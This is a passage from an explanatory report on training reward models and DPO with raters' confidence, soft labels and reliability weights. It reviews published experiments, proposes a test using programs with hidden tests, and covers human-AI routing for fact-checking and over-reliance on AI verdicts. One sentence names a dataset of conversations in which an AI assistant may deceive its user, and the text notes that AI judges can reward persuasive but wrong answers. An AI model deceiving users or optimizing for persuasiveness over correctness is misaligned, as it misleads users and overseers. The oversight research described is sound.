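Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the preference strength outside the logarithm. Their dataset adds direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 responses. Each rater said that one response was slightly better (m = 1), better (2) or much better (3). She could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equal. The researchers' scaled Bradley-Terry loss is

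L = −m log sigmoid(d)

This is a sample weight. A pair with m = 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

The margin and scaled losses penalise different errors. Suppose raters found the chosen response much better than the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response higher by only 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. If the model instead scores the rejected response higher by 3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin can draw the model away from rankings that are already correct, while scaling concentrates training on serious mistakes.

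The researchers compared the three losses on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Reward models trained from the same language model scored 91.5 with the ordinary loss, 91.5 with the margin loss and 92.7 with the scaled loss. When the researchers started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the ordinary loss gave 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7.

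The scaled loss did best in both tests, though not on every kind of task. In the first, it gained 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons and lost 1.9 on reasoning. For each loss, the researchers tried several learning rates and saved versions of the model, then reported the one with the best RewardBench score, so some of the differences may be luck. When they used the three losses in DPO, the resulting chatbots performed almost identically. They scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on one benchmark, with a margin of error of almost 3 points.

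Wang and colleagues expected scaling to reduce the effect of rating errors, because raters make more mistakes when the difference is slight. Their reasoning treats preference strength as a stand-in for confidence. This doesn't work in cases like the medicine doses, where the scaled loss would give the rater's unsure judgement three times the weight of her nearly certain one about the spelling mistake.

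The dataset also shows how much filtering can happen before any weighting. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining ratings still differed widely, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which they regarded as a sign of low confidence. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88. Agreement would have risen even if the remaining labels were no more accurate, because the filtering removes disagreement directly.

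A better argument for the filter is that restoring the 10% lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the ratings for each pair instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. The researchers did not report a test that restored the 22%. Those pairs would have had zero weight under the scaled loss anyway, but as soft labels they would have trained the model to score the two responses about equally.

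### Turning verbal ratings into soft labels

Liu and colleagues presented such a method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They turn each answer on the rating form into a number Z from 0 to 1 and use it as q in the soft-label loss. "Better" becomes 1, "the same" becomes 0.5 and "worse" becomes 0, with other values for answers in between.

The method depends on one condition. For any pair of responses, the average of Z over raters has to equal the share of the whole population that prefers the first response:

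E[Z | request and responses] = P(first response preferred)

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. If the form allows only "better" and "worse", 80% of raters should choose "better". If it also allows "the same", the condition holds when 60% choose "better" and 40% choose "the same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Under this condition, every rating scale gives the same average loss with unlimited data, so a finer scale reduces noise without changing what the model should learn. In this example, the variance of Z is 0.16 with two options and 0.06 with three. A five-point scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 can reduce it to 0.01.

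Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of models can fit random noise, is never higher with a finer scale than with a yes-or-no label. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit describes the worst case, so tightening it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will improve. The result also holds for DPO.

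To test the idea, the researchers trained two small reward models on labels of different precision. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

| Labels | Llama model (1 billion parameters) | Gemma model (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

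Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for one model and almost nothing for the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the labels gave between 93% and 94% accuracy.

These labels came from a much larger reward model's scores of the responses, not from human raters. The researchers converted the scores to probabilities and drew the coarser labels from them, which guaranteed that the labels met the condition. Part of the gain may also come from knowledge passed on from the larger model, which led the RewardBench rankings at the time.

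Human raters would meet the condition only if they gave each phrase the intended meaning. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. They used 80% for the equivalent level in their experiments, and the lay summary on the ICML page for *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as an example. The corresponding target reward gaps are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.41, so the choice of percentage matters at least as much as the choice of scale.

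### Why confidence is a different kind of soft label

A population share is neither preference strength nor confidence, and stated confidence can break Liu and colleagues' condition even when raters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the first response is in fact better, and each rater has a 70% chance of seeing this and always reports 70% confidence. Ordinary labels would have an average of 0.70. As soft labels, 70% of the reports become 0.7 and the other 30% become 0.3, so their average is

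0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Training on the soft labels counts the raters' doubt twice, once through their mistakes and again through the lower label values. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but the gap between them is 0.32 instead of 0.85.

Soft labels gave exactly the right answer in the example with longer and shorter responses, where the raters had more information about each pair than the model, whose only input was length. Here the model may be able to detect a feature that always makes the first response better, while the raters notice it only some of the time. Soft labels from calibrated raters are accurate if the raters have at least as much information as the model, but too cautious if the model has more. AISI's question is about the second case.

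Soft labels and sample weights differ most when a rater reports 50% confidence. The loss for a soft label of 0.5 is lowest when the model scores the two responses equally, so training pushes their scores together, whereas a sample weight of zero gives the comparison no effect on the model. The soft label is right if the rater found the responses equally good. But if she had no idea which of two proofs was valid, the label is wrong, and a model that had already ranked the proofs correctly would learn to score them closer together.

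Real ties are worth keeping in the training data. In another simulated experiment, Liu and colleagues trained their models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties. Replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the ordinary labels with ties made little consistent difference on RewardBench, and accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose slightly. When every label was a tie, both models did worse than guessing, because they could minimize the loss by giving every response the same reward.

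A rating form should therefore offer "about equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. The developer could then turn the first into a soft label of 0.5 and leave the second out of the training data.

### What happens to the hard examples

All confidence-based methods change the mix of data the model learns from. Suppose a developer has 800 easy pairs, on which raters are 95% sure, and 200 hard pairs, on which they are 60% sure. Under equal weights, the hard pairs make up 20% of the training signal. Under log-odds weights, they make up 3%. Soft labels reduce their share of the initial gradient to 5%, and a 70% confidence threshold removes them.

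Weighting labels by confidence is partly justified on statistical grounds, because a label that is 95% reliable carries 0.71 bits of information and one that is 60% reliable carries only 0.03. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, show that weak labels can harm a reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same human preference data, ranked the response pairs by how much higher the models scored the human's choice on average, and trained new models on each tenth of the ranking. Models trained on the lowest fifth, where the ten original models tended to disagree with the human label, did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next fifth were right about half the time.

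The clearest pairs also caused a problem. With ordinary labels, the training loss on the clearest tenth quickly fell to zero while the loss on new data rose, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved performance. A developer who kept only the most confident judgements could have the same problem. But models produced the ranking, so it doesn't show which pairs human raters would have been unsure about.

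Pairs that harm one kind of training can still be useful in another. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used two datasets of responses scored by AI models. In about half of the pairs, the two scores differed by less than 1 point. DPO gave worse results on pairs with small differences, where training can lower the probability of both responses, including the preferred one. The researchers used DPO on the easier pairs first, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the hardest ones. This beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks with AI judges. The method works when both responses are good, but it would be dangerous if the rater had unknowingly preferred a response with the wrong dose.

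A quality filter can remove the wrong examples, as Meta found with Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), earlier versions of the model judged examples of code for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter disproportionately removed difficult requests. Meta restored performance by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed. The judges were AI models and the data were example answers, but a filter based on human confidence would also tend to remove difficult requests.

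Down-weighting hard pairs does little harm if the model can learn the same thing, such as a preference for clear explanations, from easy pairs with more reliable labels. It does more harm if only the hard pairs show something, such as how to recognise a subtle security flaw. The easy pairs don't contradict the judgements in those hard pairs, so a low weight mainly slows learning, but with a single pass through the data the model may never fully learn them.

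Favoring easy pairs over hard ones may be worthwhile for an ordinary chatbot. Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving Llama 2. Hard pairs could matter more for oversight, because raters are likely to be least sure about long proofs, complex programs and specialist advice, where an undetected mistake can be most serious. A reward model trained mostly on easy pairs would still score responses to those requests, and reinforcement learning would still optimize for its scores.

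The imbalance can also grow as a system improves. Over 14 batches of ratings for Llama 2, the share marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell, because better models gave raters two good responses to choose between. A fixed confidence threshold would discard more of each new batch while keeping the older, easier comparisons at full weight.

A developer can limit this effect by setting the total weight of each kind of request in advance and using confidence only to divide that weight among the judgements of those requests. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the hard ones would keep their 20% share, and the more confident judgements among them would count for more. However, the model also learns from more mistaken labels.

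Collecting more ratings on the hard pairs would reduce those mistakes, but it is expensive. Suppose each independent rater is right 60% of the time, and the developer keeps adding raters until one response leads by six votes. The leading response is then the better one 92% of the time, but reaching that lead takes about 25 raters per pair on average.

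## What training experiments have found

Few published experiments have used raters' stated confidence to train a language model on human preferences. The most direct test so far is a side comparison in Huang and colleagues' 2026 study. Their own method estimates each rater's reliability from her agreement with other raters, without using stated confidence. Other researchers have tested related signals, mainly the confidence of AI models and agreement between raters.

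### Dropping the least confident judgements

The test used MultiPref, in which 227 raters judged 10,461 pairs of responses. The raters said they were "absolutely confident" in 69% of the 41,844 judgements, "fairly confident" in 27% and "not confident" in 3.4%, and they marked 0.7% as a "random guess". Huang and colleagues dropped the last two groups and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on the majority verdicts.

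The trained models were scored on two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares responses. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 open-ended instructions and reports how often the judge prefers the model's response to one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. Arena-Hard makes the same comparison on 500 difficult requests, but against an older version of GPT-4.

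| How the developer treats the judgements | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all equally | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Drops the least confident | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Estimates reliability (full method) | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Dropping the least confident judgements raised two scores and lowered the third. None of the changes is large enough to mean much, since the biggest was 1.5 points and a score near 45% on 500 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

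The filter was also unlikely to make much difference. It removed only 4% of the judgements, so at most 16% of the pairs lost a vote, and losing one vote out of four rarely changes the majority. The remaining judgements all counted equally, although raters had marked more than a quarter of them as only "fairly confident". The experiment therefore tested a light filter, not confidence weighting. It also didn't measure how often raters were right at each confidence level, which would be hard to do for open-ended requests.

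### Estimating reliability from agreement

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies the Dawid-Skene model to all the votes to get a reliability score for each rater and a most probable verdict for each pair. It drops pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie and weights the rest based on how strongly reliable raters agree.

To calculate the weight, the method ignores raters who voted for a tie and finds the share P of the remaining reliability that supports each response. It measures the disagreement as the entropy H of those two shares, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The sample weight is

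w = ½ (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ))

The setting λ controls how much the weights differ, and the main experiments used λ = 1. With four equally reliable raters, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if they are unanimous and 0.59 if they vote 3 to 1 (H = 0.81). This weighting is mild, since the 3-to-1 pair still counts two thirds as much as the unanimous one. The method ignores ties at this step, so two votes for A and two ties produce the same weight as four votes for A.

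The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. When trained on ordinary majority labels with the agreement weights, the model scored 38.97%, 35.77% and 42.50% on the three measures, no better than plain DPO. When trained on the estimated labels without weights, it scored 40.13%, 37.48% and 45.40%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the estimated labels.

Results from other settings give little support for steeper weights. Using 1 − H directly as the weight made a 3-to-1 pair count only a fifth as much as a unanimous one, and the length-controlled score fell to 35.54%, the same as for plain DPO. Smaller weights may also have slowed training, so steepness may not be the only cause of the drop. The best AlpacaEval scores, 41.85% and 39.08%, came with λ = 3, where every weight lies between 0.50 and 0.66. Arena-Hard scores ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% as λ changed, a larger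 difference than the confidence filter made.

The estimated labels differ from majority labels mainly in having more ties. In MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. DPO can't use ties, so the number of training pairs fell by 19%, from 9,177 to 7,424. The time per pass through the data also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues present the shorter training time as a further benefit of the method, but any filter that removed that many pairs would have the same effect.

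The researchers conclude that RGPO's gains don't simply come from removing low-confidence data, but the comparison is uneven because their stated-confidence filter removed far less data than RGPO did. A fairer comparison would drop the 19% of pairs with the lowest stated confidence and, in a separate run, a random 19%.

The researchers also tested RGPO on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. It doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. The positions showed different scoring patterns, but each may combine ratings from many people. RGPO still raised most scores, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from removing contested pairs rather than from identifying good raters.

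Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, on two base models and two datasets. RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. This consistency is better evidence than any single score. The largest gains came where training without RGPO had failed badly. After SimPO training on HelpSteer2, the Llama model scored 6.1% on Arena-Hard without RGPO and 26.1% with it, both below the 36.9% it scored before this training. The paper lists only one random seed, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the gains would hold across repeated runs or in larger models.

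### Stated confidence in classifiers

Researchers have tested stated confidence more often on classifiers, which assign items to categories. These tests are less relevant to chatbots, but they do use people's own reports. For example, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked six raters per image for the probabilities of several possible labels and trained image classifiers on their answers. The researchers believed they were the first to train on such detailed reports from individual raters.

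The effect on accuracy has been mixed. Wu and colleagues report that soft labels based on raters' confidence significantly improved their text classifiers. In *Learning with Confidence* (2024), soft labels consistently did better than ordinary labels on synthetic data with no label errors. On a real dataset with confidence scores, classifiers trained on soft labels predicted the category only as well as those trained on ordinary labels, but their confidence estimates were more accurate.

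*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) trained two language models to classify social media posts. Without weighting, both models classified better with ordinary labels than with soft ones, but soft labels made the models' confidence much better calibrated. Weighting examples by the raters' estimated reliability raised the F1 score by up to 0.041 for one model and 0.018 for the other. Recalibrating the raters' confidence reports gave the worst results, which the researchers had expected because their raters had labeled too few of the same items for the method to work.

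Training on raters' stated confidence has improved calibration more reliably than it has improved accuracy. Better calibration could still be useful in a reward model. If the reward model learns to give similar scores to two responses that raters were unsure how to rank, reinforcement learning will push less strongly toward whatever feature separates them.

### Confidence from an AI model

An AI model can supply a confidence for every pair with very little computation. *CAMEL* (2026) measured how strongly an AI judge favoured one verdict over the other, and found that the judge's accuracy rose sharply with this margin. The result comes from examples in the judge's training data, so the relationship may be weaker on new pairs.

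Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used such a margin to weight training data. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, trains a small reward model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. The small model, with at most half a billion parameters, then labels the other 70% and gives each label a weight of

w = 2p − 1

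where p is the small model's probability that the label is correct. A guess gets a weight of 0, a label at 60% gets 0.2 and one at 90% gets 0.8. Finally, a larger model trains on the weighted labels.

The researchers also tried three other formulas, each on three sets of preferences. The formula above averaged 72.7, compared with 69.4 for using p itself as the weight. A weight proportional to the log-odds averaged 70.1 with a high cap and 68.4 with a low one. These results fit the earlier arguments against using raw probabilities or log-odds to weight the loss across pairs.

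Weighting also did better than filtering. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Pairs used | Top 30% by confidence | Top 40% by confidence | All, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 58.7% | 60.2% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.2% |

These percentages show how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the response from the same model before preference training. On this measure, weighted labels from the small model did better than human labels. The Qwen model averaged 65.1% over four sets of preferences when trained on human labels for the full dataset, and 70.6% with the new method, which used 30% of the human labels. For a smaller model from another family, the averages were 66.4% and 68.8%.

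Confidence weighting may not have caused these gains. The comparison method without weights also trained its small model differently, which produced much worse labels. On the combined Qwen data, those labels matched the human ones only 52.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the small model that supplied the weights. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of better labels.

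The measure may also be unreliable. The Qwen model scored 72.0% when trained on labels that matched human choices only slightly more often than a coin toss would, and 71.1% when trained on human labels for the same pairs. Either the human labels were very noisy, or the measure responds only weakly to label quality. Different versions also started from different models, because the researchers first trained each one to imitate the preferred responses in its own training data. If they compared each result with its own starting point, a worse start would have made improvement easier. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

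Even if the gains are real, they involve a small model's confidence, which is very different from a human rater's. The model learns what people usually prefer, so its confidence is high when a pair follows a common pattern. A human rater might be confident because she has noticed a mistake that breaks the pattern.

### Letting the trained model question the labels

Cao and colleagues use the confidence of the model in training. Their method, Latent Collective Preference Optimization (LCPO), combines the model's current opinion of a pair with an estimate of how reliable the rater is. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p of being better, and the rater is right with probability η, the label is correct with probability

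w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

This is the log-odds rule with two voters, the rater and the model. The method uses w as a soft label, then updates η to the average w across that rater's labels.

The table shows the effect for a rater with η = 0.9. The push is how strongly a training step widens the reward gap in favour of the rater's choice.

| Model's probability for the rater's choice | Probability that the label is correct | Push in ordinary DPO | Push in LCPO |
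|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

LCPO greatly reduces the influence of a label that strongly conflicts with the model's own preference. Cao and colleagues say that it reverses the direction of training for such labels, but by their formulas, as long as η is above one half, it only reduces the labels' influence. This happens whether the rater or the model is wrong, so a rater's label also loses influence when she catches a persuasive error that the model favours.

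LCPO improved every score when the researchers added it to DPO and three similar methods on two base models. With DPO, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. But the datasets did not identify individual raters, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one rater. Differences in w between pairs therefore came entirely from the model's own estimates, and the results don't test whether giving better raters more weight helps.

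The gain also depended on the starting value of η. For the Mistral model, a value of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave about 31%, which is still above plain DPO but less than half the improvement. The main experiments used the value that scored best on this benchmark, so the published gain may be overstated.

A separate experiment did test individual reliability, by adding random errors to copies of a dataset as if each copy came from a different rater. LCPO's estimates of η closely followed the true error rates. Random errors are the easiest kind to detect, because they don't form a pattern that the model could learn. If raters all prefer confident wrong answers, the model can learn that preference and then treat the mistaken labels as correct.

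### Agreement between raters

Agreement between raters may also stand in for confidence, since people tend to agree when one response is clearly better. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a reward model should learn only from pairs with high agreement. From human comparisons of summaries, they formed four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a planned mixture, and a random selection.

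The mixture gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 held-out pairs, and the lowest-agreement set gave the least accurate. The researchers also checked how well each reward model's scores matched expert ratings of summaries from another dataset. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
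|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Planned mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model learned to recognise factual consistency from high-agreement pairs, but the mixture was better for coherence and relevance. The mixture also gave the best results when the researchers used the reward models to train a summariser. The highest-agreement set did not improve two of the three scores that measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A developer who kept only the clearest judgements could lose information about subtler qualities, as with the hard pairs discussed earlier.

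These correlations are probably noisy. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random selection and the planned mixture had similar levels of agreement, yet the correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 for the random selection and 0.35 for the mixture. The result most likely to hold is that the pairs with the lowest agreement make poor training data on their own, since that set did worst on almost every measure.

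*FGD-Align*, a later method that Pan, Yu and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, keeps pairs that raters disagree on but softens their labels. It converts each rater's preference strength to a number, from 0.9 for "A is clearly better" down to 0.1 for "B is clearly better". It combines the raters' numbers, giving less influence to people far from the group's consensus. It then combines criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more influence to those on which raters agree. It uses the final number as a soft label in DPO and does not use raters' stated confidence at any step.

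The trained models were tested against held-out human judgements, which avoids relying on an AI judge. On 200 MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Qwen model trained with FGD-Align picked the raters' choice 90.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for plain DPO. SimPO reached 89.5%, a difference of one pair, but it was also very confident on pairs where raters disagreed. FGD-Align scored 0.81 on a measure of how well a model's uncertainty separated contested pairs from clear ones, while DPO and SimPO both scored 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

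With the same soft label for every pair, the model matched the raters' choice at most 74.0% of the time, less often than with plain DPO, so the benefit seems to depend on softening some labels more than others.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that chance plays a large part in these scores. Pan and colleagues represent each answer as a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and report that using only the middle value lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 85.5%. Their ranges are all symmetrical and equally wide, so both versions should produce the same labels under the published formulas. The 4.5-point gap must come from something else, such as random variation between training runs or a difference between the formulas and the code.

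### What the scores measure

Most of these experiments measure whether an AI judge or a reward model prefers the new chatbot's responses. Such a judge can favour a confident tone or neat formatting, and it may share the mistakes of the raters whose data helped train it. These scores could therefore rise if weighting made a chatbot more persuasive but no more accurate. The FGD-Align test has a similar limit because it measures agreement with people, not whether those people were right.

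Most of the requests are also ones that ordinary raters can handle. Huang and colleagues give "What is a Sierpinski triangle?" as an example of a pair with high agreement and a question about keeping food warm as one with low agreement. None of these experiments tested whether weighting makes outputs more correct when raters can't easily check them, which is the case AISI asks about.

### How to test the proposal directly

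An inexpensive first step would be to use MultiPref, which already contains a confidence report for every judgement. A developer could give "absolutely confident" judgements more weight than "fairly confident" ones, instead of only dropping the least confident 4%. The developer could set the weights by measuring how often judgements at each level match the other three raters' judgements. This experiment would show whether stated confidence helps a model predict what people prefer, but not whether it helps the model learn what is correct.

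A test of confidence weighting needs outputs with correct answers that raters don't know. Programs are a good choice, because hidden tests can show which of two programs works. Raters would have a few minutes to compare two programs, then report their choice, how strongly they prefer it and their confidence from 50% to 100%, with a separate option for "I can't tell". Five raters could judge each pair independently. The developer would keep a random sample of the pairs out of training and use them as gold questions to recalibrate the raters' reports.

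The developer would then train several versions of the same model on the same judgements, changing only how much each one counts.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | The result that the other versions have to beat |
| Raw stated confidence | Whether an extra question on the form is enough |
| Recalibrated confidence | Whether gold questions make the reports more useful |
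| Reliability estimated for each rater | Whether a rater's record works better than her reports |
| Recalibrated confidence and reliability together | Whether reports add anything to the record |
| Shuffled confidence | Whether any gain comes from the reports or just from having unequal weights |

The most important control would randomly shuffle each rater's confidence reports among her own judgements. If the shuffled reports worked as well as the real ones, the reports would contain no useful information about which judgements to trust. A second control would shuffle reports only among judgements on the same type of request, to show whether weighting favours better labels or merely shifts training towards easier requests.

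Ghafouri and colleagues propose another version, which multiplies each judgement's loss by a weight based on consistency. The weight would fall if the rater contradicted herself or if rewording the request changed the verdict. A developer could also use this version where hidden tests don't exist.

The main result should be how many of the trained model's programs pass the hidden tests. New raters should also judge the programs, to show how often they approve ones that fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 52% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 9,800 problems per version if each version had its own problems. Fewer would be needed if all versions solved the same ones. With 500 separate problems per version, the improvement would have to be about 9 points. Each version should also be trained several times, because the random order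 of the data can change the result.

The versions being compared should cost the same. Reporting confidence takes little time, but gold questions and repeated questions take time that raters could spend on new pairs or on checking answers more carefully. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels improved a reward model's score by 3.2 points when raters could use search engines and AI models, compared with 1.1 points when raters were shown only extra information about the task and the qualities to look for. A developer should therefore include a version that spends the gold-question budget on better tools for raters.

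Finally, the developer should repeat the experiment with new gold questions and programs from the trained models, because weights that help early in training may do harm later.

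## Combining human and AI raters by confidence

Developers can combine verdicts from AI and human raters in two main ways. With routing, an AI rater judges every item, and humans judge only the items where the AI's confidence is low. With pooling, a human and an AI judge the same item, and a formula combines their verdicts based on each rater's confidence. Routing is cheaper because it needs fewer human judgements, and it can work with the AI's confidence alone, while pooling can also use the human's stated confidence.

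Either design is worthwhile only if human and AI raters together are more accurate than the better of the two alone, which researchers call complementarity. The main experiments measured how often the combined verdict was correct, but did not include training a model on the results.

### Sending unsure cases to humans

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested routing on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three specially trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the correct labels. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its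 confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. A single human rating was right 75.1% of the time, the human majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then used the human majority vote whenever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The middle column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

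| | All 1,918 sentences | The 1,638 with higher AI confidence | The 280 with lower AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 92.4% | 60.5% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 92.4% | 71.3% |

Both became less accurate on the sentences that the AI found difficult, but the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points and the humans' by only 11. The improvement over the AI alone is

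gain = share of items sent to humans × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points. The gain was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so new sentences would probably show a smaller gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

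The human raters in this experiment marked their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers used only the AI's confidence in their analysis. A 3-to-2 vote by hesitant raters therefore counted as much as a unanimous one, and an answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as a mistake. The raters' stated confidence might have helped the researchers decide which of these 280 human verdicts to trust.

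### Why showing the AI's verdict can backfire

Jain and colleagues tested whether raters would do better on the difficult sentences if they could see the AI's work. They formed ten groups of about 72 from the same pool of participants, including people who had taken part in the first experiment. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the same 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

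| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people follow an AI's advice on questions they would have answered better without it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and it did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

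Raters probably over-rely on the AI partly because accepting its verdict takes less work than checking it. A rater who sees only quotations has to reach a verdict herself. Routing makes the problem worse because it selects the items on which the AI is least reliable. The AI was wrong on 12% of all the sentences but on 40% of those it passed to humans. A display that helps raters on ordinary items can therefore fail on the items that a routing system gives them.

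Showing the AI's confidence did not solve the problem. Some raters saw a label such as "low (65%)" next to the verdict, with an explanation of what the number meant. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence level still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The number measures how often the AI is right on sentences like this one, but a rater can't tell from it whether the AI is right this time. If she believes her own accuracy is about 65%, following the AI seems reasonable. But if every rater did so, the human verdicts would repeat the AI's, and routing would gain nothing.

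Warnings and bonus pay did not prevent over-reliance either. Raters saw warnings in several places on the display that the AI could be misleading. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters with this bonus did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much.

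The researchers also showed raters two opposing AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and the two arguments together were twice as long as any other display, so many raters may have ignored them.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes reached 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters. Practice may explain some of this two-point gain, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing with their votes reached 90.3%. By then the evidence display made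 no significant difference, and showing the verdict and confidence as well made raters less accurate. A developer would have to repeat such tests as raters gain experience.

### A much smaller gain on varied tasks

Fact-checking suits this method because people can search the web too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method more widely, on 1,886 items from nine datasets. The items included graduate-level science questions, questions about long articles, factual questions and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI rater, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence each time. The researchers dropped one dataset because the AI got 98.3% of it right.

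In this study, people's stated confidence did affect the result. The 420 participants, also from Prolific, marked their confidence on a slider from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("completely certain"). At least three people answered each question. The researchers used 40% of the items to recalibrate the human and AI reports by isotonic regression and to choose thresholds. They then tested the combinations on the other 952 items.

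The raw slider readings were poor estimates of the chance that the majority answer was right, which it was about half the time. Their Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 that always reporting 50% would have scored. Recalibration improved the score to 0.222, so the readings did contain some information.

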